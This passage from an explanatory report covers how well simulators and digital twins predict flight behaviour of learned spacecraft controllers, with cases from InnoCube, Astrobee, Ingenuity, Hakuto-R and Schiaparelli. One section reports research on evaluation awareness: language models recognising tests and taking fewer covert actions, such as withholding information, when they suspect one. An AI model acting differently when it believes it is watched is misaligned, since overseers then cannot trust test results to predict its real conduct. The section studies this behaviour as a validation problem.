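A simpler calculation might have given the same warning. The sensor must stay within 30 degrees of the chosen direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun, which is possible only if the Sun is at least 15 degrees from that direction. If the Sun was closer than that at 1,250 seconds, no controller could have met both requirements, and an orbit calculation could have predicted this in advance. Otherwise, a better controller might have met both. Comparing BetterNet with this calculation would show how much the activations add.

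A network's activations can't add information that isn't already in its inputs, at least if the network has no memory, because it computes every activation from those inputs. They may put that information in a more convenient form. A stuck wheel would show up in the activations only after it had changed one of the inputs.

### InnoCube's slower turns

The University of Würzburg's controller had a harder task than the CubeSat's because it commanded the reaction wheels directly, once a second. It ran on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite that went into orbit in January 2025. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the controller's first run, on October 30, 2025, as the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. An earlier project for the European satellite OPS-SAT had tested full control by its network only in simulation and on the ground.

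The engineers later fine-tuned the network for tighter safety limits, and on December 17 it carried out seven turns in a row. The engineers also simulated these turns, starting from the attitude and rotation rates in the satellite's telemetry. The table gives the settling time, which is how long the satellite took to get within one degree of its target on all three axes and stay there for at least 15 seconds.

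| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation (seconds) | 14 | 38 | 38 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 36 |
| Orbit (seconds) | 44 | 92 | 66 | 44 | 96 | 74 | 44 |

The last six turns were all the same 120-degree rotation. They took an average of 37 seconds in simulation and 69 seconds in orbit. The simulated times never differed by more than 2 seconds, but in orbit the slowest turn took more than twice as long as the fastest. In another set of six turns, to different attitudes, the satellite was slower than the simulation five times and faster once.

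The wheels were largely responsible. After the satellite switched them on, each could take up to about 20 seconds to respond, and the delay varied at random. Near standstill, a wheel sometimes did not respond to commands for several seconds and then jumped, and its reported speed could be wrong by more than 150 revolutions per minute. The simulator included none of this. Djebko and colleagues could have added it once they had flight data, but left it out to see whether the network could handle unexpected behaviour.

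All 13 turns in the two sets ended within one degree of the target, both in orbit and in simulation. This is better evidence than the CubeSat comparison that simulation can predict flight behaviour in advance, because the engineers had written the one-degree threshold into the reward before the flight.

Feedback explains how a simulator can be right about the end of a turn and wrong about the rest. Suppose a controller tries to remove half of the remaining error at each step, but the wheels deliver only a fraction *g* of the turn it asks for. The error *e* then follows

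*e*(*t*+1) = (1 − *g*/2) × *e*(*t*)

With perfect wheels (*g* = 1), a 90-degree error falls below one degree after 7 steps. With wheels that deliver half of each commanded turn (*g* = 0.5), it takes 16 steps. The satellite gets within one degree of its target in both cases because the controller keeps measuring and correcting the remaining error.

Final accuracy is therefore an easier test of a simulator than settling time. Settling time matters if the satellite has to photograph a target before it passes out of view. The CubeSat results fit this pattern, since simulation and flight differed most just after large turns.

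The one-degree result also depends on the accuracy of the gyroscopes. InnoCube has no instrument that measures its absolute attitude accurately, so the engineers used gyroscopes, which measure rotation rates, to calculate how far the satellite had rotated since the start of each turn. If a gyroscope is off by 0.01 degrees per second, the true attitude drifts by one degree in 100 seconds while the reported error stays at zero. The results therefore show that the network controlled the attitude calculated from the gyroscope readings, but they are weaker evidence of where the satellite was pointing.

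InnoCube's standard controller, which follows a simple formula, got within one degree in only three of its seven turns. This is weak evidence about learned controllers in general, because the strictest pointing requirement of the satellite's main mission was 17 degrees, and nobody had tuned the standard controller to be more accurate than that.

### A failed docking on the space station

The US Naval Research Laboratory tested a learned controller on one of NASA's Astrobees. These cube-shaped robots are about 30 centimetres across and use fans to fly around inside the International Space Station.

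Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, describe training the network on 10,000 simulated robots at once. They counted a manoeuvre as a success if the robot finished within ten centimetres and 20 degrees of its goal. Their first network trained on widely varied goals from the start and succeeded in about 10% of simulated tests. Another network, the one that flew, started with an easy goal and worked up through 22 levels, with increasing variation in the goals and the robot's mass. It succeeded in 92% of simulated tests.

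The team then tried the network on an identical robot on Earth, floating on a film of air above a granite table. The robot could slide and turn but not tip over or move up or down. It finished within the limits, but drifted sideways and rotated off course much as the simulator had predicted.

The flight test on May 27, 2025, consisted of eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. When the robot left its dock, it stopped short of its half-metre target but within the limits. In the simulated station, the learned controller had slightly overshot, according to *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025).

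Later, the robot's first attempt to redock failed. Its position error grew too large, so its software switched to the standard controller, which held it still. An operator started a second attempt, which succeeded even though the radio link dropped out.

Chapin and colleagues couldn't determine the cause from their data. They suspect that the robot misjudged its position, possibly because the station was moving. The training simulation contained only the robot, so it could hardly have revealed this problem. The network relied on other software for the robot's position, and if that position was wrong, the robot would miss the dock even if the network responded to it perfectly.

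If the other seven manoeuvres all count as successes, the flight success rate was 88%, close to the 92% in simulation. But with only eight attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 47% to 99.7%. The eight manoeuvres also weren't a random sample of the simulated ones.

The standard controller was also more accurate than the network in the team's comparisons. The flight showed that a network trained entirely in simulation could control the robot well enough for simple movements, with a fallback for when it couldn't.

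### Real cameras and simulated ones

Astrobee's docking failure may have begun with its position estimate, and such estimates often depend on cameras. To measure how much difference real sensors make, Ahmed, Bates and colleagues (2025) at Stanford ran the same navigation and control software through three approaches to another satellite, first with simulated sensors and then with real ones in a laboratory. They report the results in *Digital and Robotic Twinning for Validation of Proximity Operations and Formation Flying*.

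They call the first set-up a digital twin and the second a robotic twin. In stricter terms, these are a simulator and a testbed, because neither follows a particular spacecraft in flight. For one of the close approaches, two robot arms held a camera and a half-scale model of the target, and moved them to match the simulated flight. Lamps simulated sunlight and light reflected from the Earth.

The table compares the number of thruster manoeuvres and the total change in speed they produced (delta-v), a measure of fuel use.

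| Approach | Manoeuvres, simulated | Manoeuvres, hardware | Delta-v, simulated | Delta-v, hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 75 km to 100 m, by camera | 61 | 90 | 4.69 m/s | 4.75 m/s |
| Within about 10 m, by camera | 11 | 13 | 5.78 mm/s | 6.91 mm/s |
| Within about 10 m, by satellite navigation signals | 12 | 11 | 12.5 mm/s | 15.6 mm/s |

In the long approach, the hardware run needed almost 50% more manoeuvres than the simulation but only about 1% more fuel. A small difference in the estimated position had delayed one manoeuvre, and the two runs then took different paths to the same places. For this approach, the simulator was a good guide to total fuel use but not to when the thrusters would fire. In the close approaches, the hardware runs used 20% and 25% more fuel than the simulations.

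Only the close approach by camera depended on a learned component, a neural network that finds known points on the target in each image. The average position error rose from 4.6 centimetres with simulated images to 12.5 centimetres with the real camera. Ahmed and colleagues traced the period with the largest errors to the real images, in which the target stood out less clearly from the background than in the computer-generated images used to train the network. For some points, the network gave two possible locations or a faint smear instead of one clear location.

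Not all of this would happen in space, because the testbed introduced an error of its own. The team's software blanks out the laboratory behind the target, but in one of the bad images it left something visible beside the satellite. Each approach also had only one run of each kind, so a different starting position could change the percentages in the table a good deal. The team list further checks against data from space as future work.

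### Would a model that recognised a test behave the same in flight?

So far, the differences between ground and flight have come from wheels, sensors and starting conditions. A general-purpose language model could add another, because it might realise it was being tested and act differently. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them to tell which were which. Given a random transcript of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing. Recognising a test matters if it changes behaviour, and Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing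 Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found evidence that models took fewer covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information, when they were more aware of being in a test.

Neither study put a model in charge of a spacecraft, so we can only guess how far their results apply to one. A ground test would give a model plenty of clues that it was being tested. Every run might use the same date, the sensor noise might be unrealistically smooth, and the spacecraft might have more faults in an afternoon than most missions have in a year.

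If a model were more careful when it noticed clues that it was being tested, extra testing wouldn't help much. A thousand clean runs would give a good estimate of how the model behaves when it suspects a test, but it might behave differently in flight. The Remote Agent's ground tests never included certain conditions, and here the missing condition would be a situation in which everything looks real to the model.

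Engineers can avoid the problem by checking each output. JPL's check of Claude's routes for Perseverance, for example, didn't depend on whether Claude thought the work was an exercise. Engineers couldn't check a model this way if it made its choices on board. They could replay real flight data to it, which would remove many of the clues that it was being tested, but a recording can't respond to the model's commands.

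The concern doesn't directly apply to the small networks that have flown. InnoCube's network receives 39 numbers, which describe the satellite's motion, its wheels and the magnetic field over two consecutive seconds. Astrobee's receives only the robot's velocities and its distance and rotation from the goal. These inputs contain no dates, file names or instructions. All of the networks' rewards also came from simulation, so training never rewarded them for behaving differently anywhere else.

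*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* describes trained control networks as typically "static and deterministic". These properties make the networks' commands easy to replay on Earth, but they aren't what protects the networks from evaluation awareness. A language model with fixed parameters and repeatable answers can still recognise a test from clues in its inputs, because it learned in training what tests look like.

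A small network can still act differently in flight when its inputs differ from those in simulation, as InnoCube's network did when the satellite's wheels stuck. A network that kept learning in orbit would also be harder to validate, because its parameters would no longer be the ones the engineers had tested.

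## What happens when the spacecraft or its software changes after the twin was built?

Until engineers update the twin, it keeps predicting how the spacecraft would have behaved before the change. They can often correct the twin's physics using ordinary telemetry, because a sticky wheel or a weak thruster affects how the spacecraft moves. Changes to the decision-making software are harder to track, especially if the software learns on board.

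Changes to the spacecraft, its software or its surroundings after the twin was built are called drift, whether gradual or sudden. Drift can start in the hardware, the surroundings, stored software and data, or software that learns.

### Hardware that no longer fits its model

In 2020, the year it launched, Solar Orbiter began pointing less accurately than it should have. Carrillo Barrenechea, Karsli Terjan and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling AI-in-the-Loop AOCS Algorithms on In-Flight Hardware*, report that engineers later attributed the problem to unstable friction in the reaction wheels. A twin that still used the wheels' design friction would have kept predicting the old accuracy, and would have been unreliable for validating any onboard decision that depended on holding the spacecraft steady.

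Engineers retuned the controller by hand. A team at Airbus then developed HOPAS, which adds a small neural network to a conventional controller. The network tries random variations in the commands and learns from those that improve the pointing. In a simulator with a disturbance like the real one, HOPAS pointed the spacecraft almost ten times more accurately than the hand-tuned controller. The team had to put the disturbance into the simulator first, so the result is better evidence that learning can compensate for a known fault than that it can handle a new one.

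Carrillo Barrenechea and colleagues next adapted HOPAS for OPS-SAT, a small satellite that the European Space Agency (ESA) used to test new software. OPS-SAT estimated its attitude from other sensors because its star tracker, a camera used to determine attitude from the stars, did not work. A twin with a working star tracker would have given the controller better attitude information than it had in orbit.

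### A helicopter over bare sand

A vehicle can run into problems without any change to its hardware or software, as the Ingenuity Mars helicopter did. Its engineers planned up to five flights in 30 days, but it flew 72 times in almost three years. It measured its motion by tracking features on the ground with a downward-facing camera. The engineers had designed this system for flat, pebbly terrain, but by the last flight the helicopter was among steep sand ripples with few features to track.

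That flight, on January 18, 2024, was meant to be a short vertical hop. According to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), Ingenuity climbed 12 metres, hovered, and began its descent after 19 seconds. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features. The helicopter landed with too much sideways speed, and the impact on the slope probably tipped it so abruptly that all four rotor blades snapped.

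The investigators call this the most likely explanation but say others are also consistent with the data. SpaceNews reported that at a briefing in December 2024, Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, gave the root cause as "degraded navigation due to visually bland terrain", possibly combined with steep local slopes.

A twin that copied the helicopter perfectly but simulated pebbly ground would have predicted a safe landing. To predict the crash, it would have needed a realistic model of the sand's texture and slope. The team had some warning. Ingenuity had photographed smooth terrain on its 70th flight, four weeks earlier, and NASA JPL's *After Three Years on Mars, NASA's Ingenuity Helicopter Mission Ends* (2024) notes that the navigation system had difficulty tracking it. But the helicopter survived that flight and the next one, so the danger would have been less clear then than it is in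 hindsight.

### Changed files and flipped bits

Engineers regularly change a spacecraft's software and can install the same version in the twin, but the spacecraft may later undo the change by itself. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a CubeSat whose flight computer keeps a read-only copy of its original software. Engineers can upload a patched version, but if it fails, the computer goes back to the original at the next restart. This safeguard is sensible, but the twin could then be running the patch while the spacecraft is not, and engineers might not know unless telemetry includes the version number.

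Faults can also change stored data. ESA's *HOPAS on OPS-SAT* (2022) reports that OPS-SAT's file system became corrupted in June 2022 and again that December. The team noticed because the corruption interrupted its tests, but a single wrong number in a neural network might be much harder to notice.

Radiation can cause this kind of error by flipping a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or the reverse. *Machine Learning in Space* (Lange, Fontana and colleagues, 2024) cites one spacecraft whose data recorder had over 200 flips a day. A flip can change one of a neural network's weights, the parameters it learned in training.

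The effect depends on which bit flips. Computers store a weight in something like scientific notation, with a sign, a string of digits and an exponent. Flipping one of the last digits barely changes the number, but flipping an exponent bit can change it enormously. In Lange and colleagues' example, one flip multiplies 12.38 by 2³², turning it into about 53 billion.

Lange and colleagues tested the effect of bit flips on three networks they had trained to find clouds in satellite images. They flipped one random bit in one layer of a network, measured its accuracy on 50 images, and repeated this 50 times for each of the 44 layers and each type of bit. Most flips had a negligible effect. Exponent flips in the first and last layers did the most harm, and some flips in the digits slightly improved the results.

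These results are reassuring for cloud detection, though the flips were simulated on an ordinary computer. A controller could be more vulnerable because it uses the same weights at every step, so one badly corrupted weight could spoil every command until the spacecraft reloaded the network.

Lange and colleagues reviewed 63 papers on machine learning for satellites and found only seven with tests in orbit. Those tests had no radiation-free run for comparison, so they couldn't show what radiation had done to the results. A copy on the ground could provide that comparison if engineers gave it the same inputs and it did exactly the same arithmetic. Any difference in the output would then point to a change on board.

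A checksum is a less demanding test. Lupu and colleagues had their CubeSat check every stored file six and 12 months after launch, and it found no errors. They needed full scans because the file system normally checks a file only when something reads it. However, the storage drive had been on for only about 45 hours that year, and the scans did not cover the working copies that the processor uses during a calculation.

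### Learning in orbit

Most machine learning models used on spacecraft are trained on Earth. OrbitAI, an experiment on the OPS-SAT satellite, instead trained its models on board to recognise when the satellite should protect its camera lens from sunlight. Labrèche reports in *OPS-SAT OrbitAI* that one model reached a balanced accuracy of 89%, which is the average of its success rates on cases that call for protection and cases that don't.

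The models needed labelled examples. *On-Board Software as a Service for Machine Learning* (Guzman, Labrèche and colleagues, 2022) describes a repeat of the experiment on Earth, in which a program labelled each example 1 if the sensor value was below 1.0472 (60 degrees in radians) and 0 otherwise. This rule made the trained models easy to check but also somewhat unnecessary, since a satellite could apply the rule directly. OrbitAI was therefore a good demonstration of training in orbit, but an easy case for validation.

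HOPAS was a more ambitious plan for the same satellite, because the network would have learned from the effects of its own commands. HOPAS had not run in orbit when Carrillo Barrenechea and colleagues described the project. Much of the difficulty was getting data from the attitude hardware. The team wanted a reading every half second, but one request took more than 13 seconds.

In August and December 2025, Lupu and colleagues trained a much larger network aboard their CubeSat to outline the Moon in images from a thermal camera. Engineers on Earth labelled 40 of the satellite's own images and sent up the labels. The August training started from weights that had been on board since launch and took about 13 minutes. The trained network's outlines scored above 0.9 on a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the engineers' labels. This is a good score, but the evidence is limited because the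 engineers' split of the data would leave only eight of the 40 images for testing.

The satellite then used the network to keep its camera pointed at the Moon. The results from January 2026 show that the weights alone can reveal little about behaviour. On January 9, the pointing error averaged 580 pixels over the first three minutes. On January 26, it averaged 7.4 pixels with weights from the same December training.

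The difference came from the settings around the network. Engineers had accidentally doubled the size of each correction, so the satellite kept overshooting. By January 26, they had cut the corrections to a quarter of their earlier size and doubled how often the satellite processed images. A ground copy with the right weights but the old settings would have predicted large swings.

### Why a good fit can mislead

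When a twin's output disagrees with telemetry, engineers can adjust its parameters until the two match. In *Digital-Twin-Enabled Multi-Spacecraft On-Orbit Operations*, Henao-Garcia, Kapteyn and colleagues describe doing this continuously for a spacecraft approaching another that can't control itself. They use connected twins for motion and propulsion to estimate the spacecraft's position, velocity and thruster health, so the controller can plan around a weak thruster. So far, they have demonstrated this only in a simulation that treated each spacecraft as a point moving in a plane.

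Suppose a ten-second burn should change a spacecraft's speed by 1 metre per second, but telemetry shows a change of 0.8. Engineers could reduce the thruster's strength in the twin by 20%, and the twin would match the telemetry. But perhaps the thruster was at full strength and its valve closed two seconds early. If the valve did the same during a 100-second burn, the speed change would fall short by 2%, while the recalibrated twin would predict a shortfall of 20%.

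In 2001, the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan published a widely used way of describing this problem. They wrote an observation as a scaled model output plus a discrepancy and noise:

*z* = *ρ* × *η*(*s*, *k*) + *δ*(*s*) + *ε*

Here *z* is the observation, *η*(*s*, *k*) is the model's output in conditions *s* with parameters *k*, *ρ* is a scale factor, and *ε* is random noise. The term *δ*(*s*) is the model discrepancy, the error that remains even when the parameters have their best values. Its size can vary with the conditions.

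For example, suppose the true drag on a reaction wheel is 2 + 0.01 × speed, with speed in revolutions per minute (rpm), but the twin assumes that drag is proportional to speed. Engineers measure 12 units of drag at 1,000 rpm, so they set the twin's drag to 0.012 × speed. The twin now matches the telemetry exactly at that speed, but at 3,000 rpm it predicts 36 units of drag when the true value is 32.

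If *ρ* is 1 and there is no noise, the discrepancy at speed *s* is

*δ*(*s*) = (2 + 0.01*s*) − 0.012*s* = 2 − 0.002*s*

The twin's error is zero at 1,000 rpm, where the engineers took their measurement. A thousand more readings at that speed would make the twin look better supported without revealing the error. One reading at 3,000 rpm would expose it, because no single multiple of speed gives both 12 at 1,000 rpm and 32 at 3,000 rpm.

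Recalibration can even make the forecast worse. Suppose the wheel wears and the constant part of the drag rises from 2 to 4. The drag at 1,000 rpm is now 14, so the engineers change the twin's drag to 0.014 × speed. At 3,000 rpm, the twin now predicts 42 units, but the actual drag is 34. Without that change, it would have predicted 36, which is closer.

An error like this can make the twin reject a good command or approve a bad one. If the motor can overcome 40 units of drag, the recalibrated twin would wrongly reject a command to spin the wheel at 3,000 rpm. At 100 rpm, it predicts 1.4 units of drag when the actual drag is 5, so it might approve a command too weak to move the wheel properly.

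Adding a discrepancy term doesn't solve the problem by itself. In the original example, a drag of 0.01 × speed with a constant discrepancy of 2 gives the same totals as a drag of 0.012 × speed with a discrepancy of 2 − 0.002 × speed, so engineers can't tell which is right from measurements of total drag. They need other information, such as a laboratory test of a similar wheel near standstill, and they have to be cautious about speeds for which they have no data.

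Sometimes the twin needs a new mechanism rather than a new parameter value. The HOPAS team first tuned the measurement noise in its OPS-SAT simulator to match telemetry. After tests in orbit, it also added a simulation of the slow data link between the experiment's computer and the attitude hardware, according to ESA. Readings arrived ten seconds late, and adjusting the noise could not have reproduced that delay.

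One test also left a discrepancy that the team couldn't explain. The satellite's rotation about one axis changed by roughly 0.6 degrees per second with no command to the wheels. The team could have added an invented force to the simulator to reproduce the change, but would have had no reason to expect the same force in the next test. Carrillo Barrenechea and colleagues planned to investigate the drift before letting their software control the satellite.

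### Keeping the copy of the software up to date

A twin that checks onboard decisions needs a model of the vehicle and a copy of its decision-making software. Telemetry about wheel drag can correct the vehicle model, but it doesn't update the software copy.

Updating only the physics can make the twin less accurate. Suppose a turn needs 10 units of torque and worn reaction wheels lose 2 units. The onboard network has learned to command 12, so the spacecraft turns correctly. The original twin has unworn wheels and the original network, which commands 10, so its two errors cancel and it also predicts a correct turn. If engineers add the wear but keep the old network, the twin predicts only 8 units of torque and a slow turn.

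To update the software copy, the spacecraft has to send down different information for different kinds of change:

| Change on board | What the ground copy needs |
|---|---|
| A software update, or a return to an older version | The version number, a checksum and the current settings |
| A corrupted weight | A checksum to detect it, then the affected part of the file |
| Training on a fixed set of examples | The new weights, or everything needed to repeat the training |
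| Continuous learning | The weights and memory at a known moment, then a log of everything that changed them |

Lupu and colleagues' trained weights take up 6.5 megabytes, which would take about 3.6 hours to send at the 4 kilobits per second available to Deep Space 1. But the ground team already had the starting weights, the images and the labels, so it could in principle repeat the training on an identical computer. If the new weights had the same checksum as those on the satellite, the satellite would not need to send the full file. The checksums would match only if both computers used the images in the same order and rounded every sum the same way.

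Without such a repeat, a checksum is less useful after learning than before it. The weights are supposed to change during training, so a new checksum could mean that the network has learned, that radiation has damaged it, or both. The spacecraft could record a checksum as soon as training ends, and any later change would then be a sign of corruption.

The weights may also not be enough, because some networks keep a memory of earlier steps. Carrillo Barrenechea and colleagues point out that HOPAS would produce different outputs from identical telemetry as its memory changed. If the software ran twice a second and waited 13 seconds for a new reading, it would process the old one about 26 times. A ground copy that processed each reading only once would have a different memory and might choose a different command.

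The team planned for these delays. When a reading was old, the software would set the torque command to zero but still run the network so that its memory stayed up to date. An accurate ground copy would therefore need a record of when each reading arrived and which readings the software had used more than once.

HOPAS was designed to save its weights in a file between sessions and to log its intermediate data. OrbitAI's public records include flight logs, training data and saved models from its first runs on board. Files like these are a good starting point for a copy if the spacecraft saves them at the same moment and labels them clearly.

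### From training on Earth to training in orbit

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* describes three likely phases in the use of learned software. In the first, which is current practice, engineers train a network on Earth and the spacecraft only runs it. They have plenty of time to test the network before using it, and its weights should not change afterwards.

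In the second phase, engineers keep training the network on Earth with new flight data and periodically send updates to the spacecraft. They have a copy of every version on the ground, so the twin is fairly easy to keep current. Testing becomes harder because each update is a new controller.

In the third phase, the spacecraft trains the network itself. One advantage is that it can send and receive less data. Lupu and colleagues' labels took up 172 kilobytes, about a fortieth the size of the weights. *Fast model inference and training on-board of Satellites* (2023) suggests that a satellite could sometimes get labels without help from the ground, for example by observing a place whose condition is already known or by using data from a satellite with better instruments.

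*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* describes onboard training as a future possibility. It has already happened for image recognition, and three people who worked on that paper also worked on *Learning in Orbit*. The paper also argues that onboard training necessarily limits testing before use. This is true if the spacecraft uses its new weights immediately, but it can wait. Lupu and colleagues' satellite first trained its network in August and didn't use it for pointing until late November, which would have been enough time to send the weights down and test them on Earth.

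Continuous learning removes that pause. According to the paper, safety in the third phase is expected to rely heavily on watchdogs and on guardrails that keep the spacecraft within set limits. A limit on how close a sensor may point to the Sun doesn't depend on a network's weights, but a watchdog might. Engineers fitted BetterNet, the watchdog from the CubeSat test, to the activations of one fixed network. New weights would change those activations even in familiar situations, so engineers would probably have to refit the watchdog as the network learned.

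The paper does not cover how to verify continuous learning in orbit, which it says "will require supplementary techniques". This is difficult partly because the ground copy would always be out of date. If a rover on Mars updated its network once a minute, the weights it sent could be 22 versions old when they reached Earth, before engineers had run any tests.

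## How should a simulator's prediction be weighed against live sensor data?

Engineers normally weight the prediction and the sensor data by their uncertainties, so the more precise of the two counts for more. This works well when they roughly agree. If they differ by far more than their uncertainties allow, at least one of them is wrong, and weighting can't show which. Two landers crashed, one on the Moon and one on Mars, after their software resolved this kind of conflict wrongly.

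### Weighting by uncertainty

The usual method is the Kalman filter, which JPL's engineers also used to fill the gaps between battery measurements. Henao-Garcia and colleagues consider such filters suitable for keeping a spacecraft's twin up to date. They note that measurements in orbit can be noisy, infrequent or corrupted, which makes the model's predictions more important.

Suppose a simulation predicts that a lander is 1,000 metres above the ground, with a standard deviation of 30 metres. The lander's radar reads 1,040 metres, with a standard deviation of 10. The filter works with variances, which are the squares of these standard deviations, so the prediction's variance *P* is 900 and the radar's variance *R* is 100. The weight given to the radar, called the Kalman gain, is

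*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*) = 900 / (900 + 100) = 0.9

The difference between the reading and the prediction, here 40 metres, is the innovation. The filter moves the prediction towards the reading by a fraction *K* of the innovation:

estimate = 1,000 + 0.9 × 40 = 1,036 metres

This choice of *K* makes the combined estimate as precise as possible. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the estimate is (1 − *K*)²*P* + *K*²*R*, which is lowest when *K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*). Here the lowest variance is 90, which gives a standard deviation of about 9.5 metres. This is slightly better than the radar's 10 metres, even though the prediction's standard deviation is three times the radar's.

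The result depends on accurate values for *P* and *R*. If the engineers had wrongly given the prediction a standard deviation of 3 metres, *K* would be only 0.08 and the estimate would be 1,003 metres, giving almost no weight to a good reading. Engineers can easily make this mistake because they often estimate *P* from the spread of simulated runs, which leaves out model discrepancy.

### When the two are too far apart

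Before using a reading, many filters test whether the innovation is plausible. If *P* and *R* are right, the innovation has a standard deviation of √(*P* + *R*), or 31.6 metres in the example. A typical rule is to reject any reading whose innovation is more than three times this, about 95 metres. The 40-metre innovation passes, but with the overconfident prediction the limit would shrink to 31 metres and the filter would reject the same good reading.

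Some good readings fail by chance. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one reading in 370 will be outside the three-standard-deviation limit. At ten readings a second, that is about one every 37 seconds, so the software can't treat every failure as an emergency. A common solution is to skip an isolated failed reading and respond only if the failures continue.

Engineers can also test a series of innovations together. In a well-tuned filter, innovations are independent and average zero, so the average of 20 should have a standard deviation of 31.6 / √20, or about 7 metres. If the average were 25 metres, something would almost certainly be biased, even if every reading had passed the test individually.

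Now suppose the radar reading jumps from 1,040 to 4,040 metres. The innovation is 3,040 metres, or 96 standard deviations. The radar may have failed, or the lander may have crossed the edge of a cliff, since a radar altimeter measures the distance to whatever is below it. The test uses only the size of the difference, which is the same in both cases.

The estimate stays at 1,000 metres if the software rejects the reading and becomes 3,736 metres if the software accepts it. If the radar is right, the second estimate is still 304 metres too low, because the filter gives the bad prediction a tenth of the weight.

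Rejecting the reading can also prevent the filter from correcting the error. The uncertainty in a filter's prediction should grow while it goes without measurements, eventually widening the limit enough for the filter to accept radar readings again. If the prediction's standard deviation grew by 1 metre every second, this would take about 16 minutes, which is too long for a lander close to the ground.

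### A good reading rejected

Something similar happened to the first lander built by ispace, a Japanese company. The lander, part of the Hakuto-R programme, began its descent to the Moon from an altitude of about 100 kilometres on April 26, 2023. ispace (2023) published its analysis of the flight data a month later.

On its way to the landing site, the lander passed over the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres, and its measured altitude rose sharply. Mehta's *Moon Monday #129* identifies the crater as Atlas and reports that the laser rangefinder had measured the change correctly. But the reading differed from the software's own estimate by more than the allowed limit, so the software attributed the difference to a faulty sensor and ignored the rangefinder from then on.

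The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second in an upright position, as planned, but when its estimated altitude was zero, its true altitude was about 5 kilometres. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell. At 1 metre per second, it would have needed more than 80 minutes to reach the ground. The cliff accounts for about 3 kilometres of the error, and the company did not explain the other 2 in its announcement.

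The filter was sensibly meant to keep the lander stable if the altimeter broke. Its weakness was that a single decision about the altimeter held for the rest of the flight, even though later evidence contradicted it. A lander just above the ground and still descending should touch down within seconds, but this one kept descending without touching anything.

ispace had run numerous landing simulations. But it changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021, and found after the crash that the simulations had not adequately covered the terrain along the new route. In a simulation without the cliff, the altimeter and the estimate would have stayed close together. A limit that was far too tight for the real route could therefore have looked safe in every run.

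### An impossible altitude accepted

ESA's Schiaparelli, a test lander for later missions, reached Mars on October 19, 2016. It opened its parachute 12 kilometres up, at 1,730 kilometres per hour, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The inquiry board's report, *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), describes what went wrong.

As the parachute filled, the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure, and the sensor raised a saturation flag. While the flag was up, the software calculated the lander's attitude as if it were turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, when in fact it was swinging back and forth. By the time the flag cleared, the attitude estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees and showed the lander almost upside down.

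The engineers had expected the flag to stay up for only 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees per second, for example, an error of about 2 degrees would build up in that time, while an error of 165 degrees would take 1.1 seconds. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had been as short as the engineers expected.

The radar worked properly when it came on. It measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software had to correct this distance for the lander's tilt:

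altitude = distance × cos(tilt)

The true tilt was small. An incorrect tilt of 165 degrees has a cosine of −0.97, and multiplying by it turns a true altitude of 3.7 kilometres into −3.6 kilometres.

The software checked the radar against the motion sensors, and the check failed for more than five seconds. It was programmed to use the radar anyway, because landing without it was impossible, but it also kept its wrong estimate of the tilt. According to the inquiry, the software "was instructed to mix inconsistent information".

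The negative altitude met the condition for releasing the parachute. It also affected the rule for switching off the thrusters, which depended on the lander's energy. For each kilogram, the energy is

*E* = *g* × altitude + speed² / 2

Gravity on Mars, *g*, is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so an altitude of −3,600 metres contributes about −13,300 joules per kilogram. A speed of 100 metres per second would add only 5,000. The total was far below the limit for switching off the thrusters, which fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at roughly 540 kilometres per hour.

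The two landers made opposite errors. Hakuto-R rejected a correct altimeter measurement because it conflicted with a bad prediction, while Schiaparelli kept an estimate based on a saturated sensor and used it to misread a correct altimeter measurement. But both designs treated the altimeter as the likely source of error. The ispace filter guarded against altimeter faults, and the inquiry found that Schiaparelli's designers had considered only radar failures as a cause of disagreement.

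Always trusting the altimeter might have saved the first lander but not the second, Schiaparelli, which did use its radar. To land safely, Schiaparelli would also have had to discard its estimate of its tilt.

Tolker-Nielsen recommends several checks for future landers. Some follow from physics, such as rejecting a negative altitude. Others compare the estimate with what engineers expect, such as that altitude won't change by kilometres in one second and that the descent will roughly follow the timeline prepared before the flight. Either type could have caught Schiaparelli's error. However, the ispace filter also relied on expectations, and it rejected a correct measurement. A negative altitude is impossible while the lander is above the ground, but a sudden change in altitude may come from flying over a cliff, so that change should prompt a search for more evidence.

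### How a third source can settle it

Bayes' rule shows what that evidence has to do. Let *S* mean that the sensor has failed, and *M* that the sensor works but the model's prediction is wrong. After some evidence *D*, the odds between them are

*P*(*S* | *D*) / *P*(*M* | *D*) = [*P*(*S*) / *P*(*M*)] × [*P*(*D* | *S*) / *P*(*D* | *M*)]

The first fraction on the right gives the odds before the evidence arrived. The second compares how well each explanation predicts the evidence.

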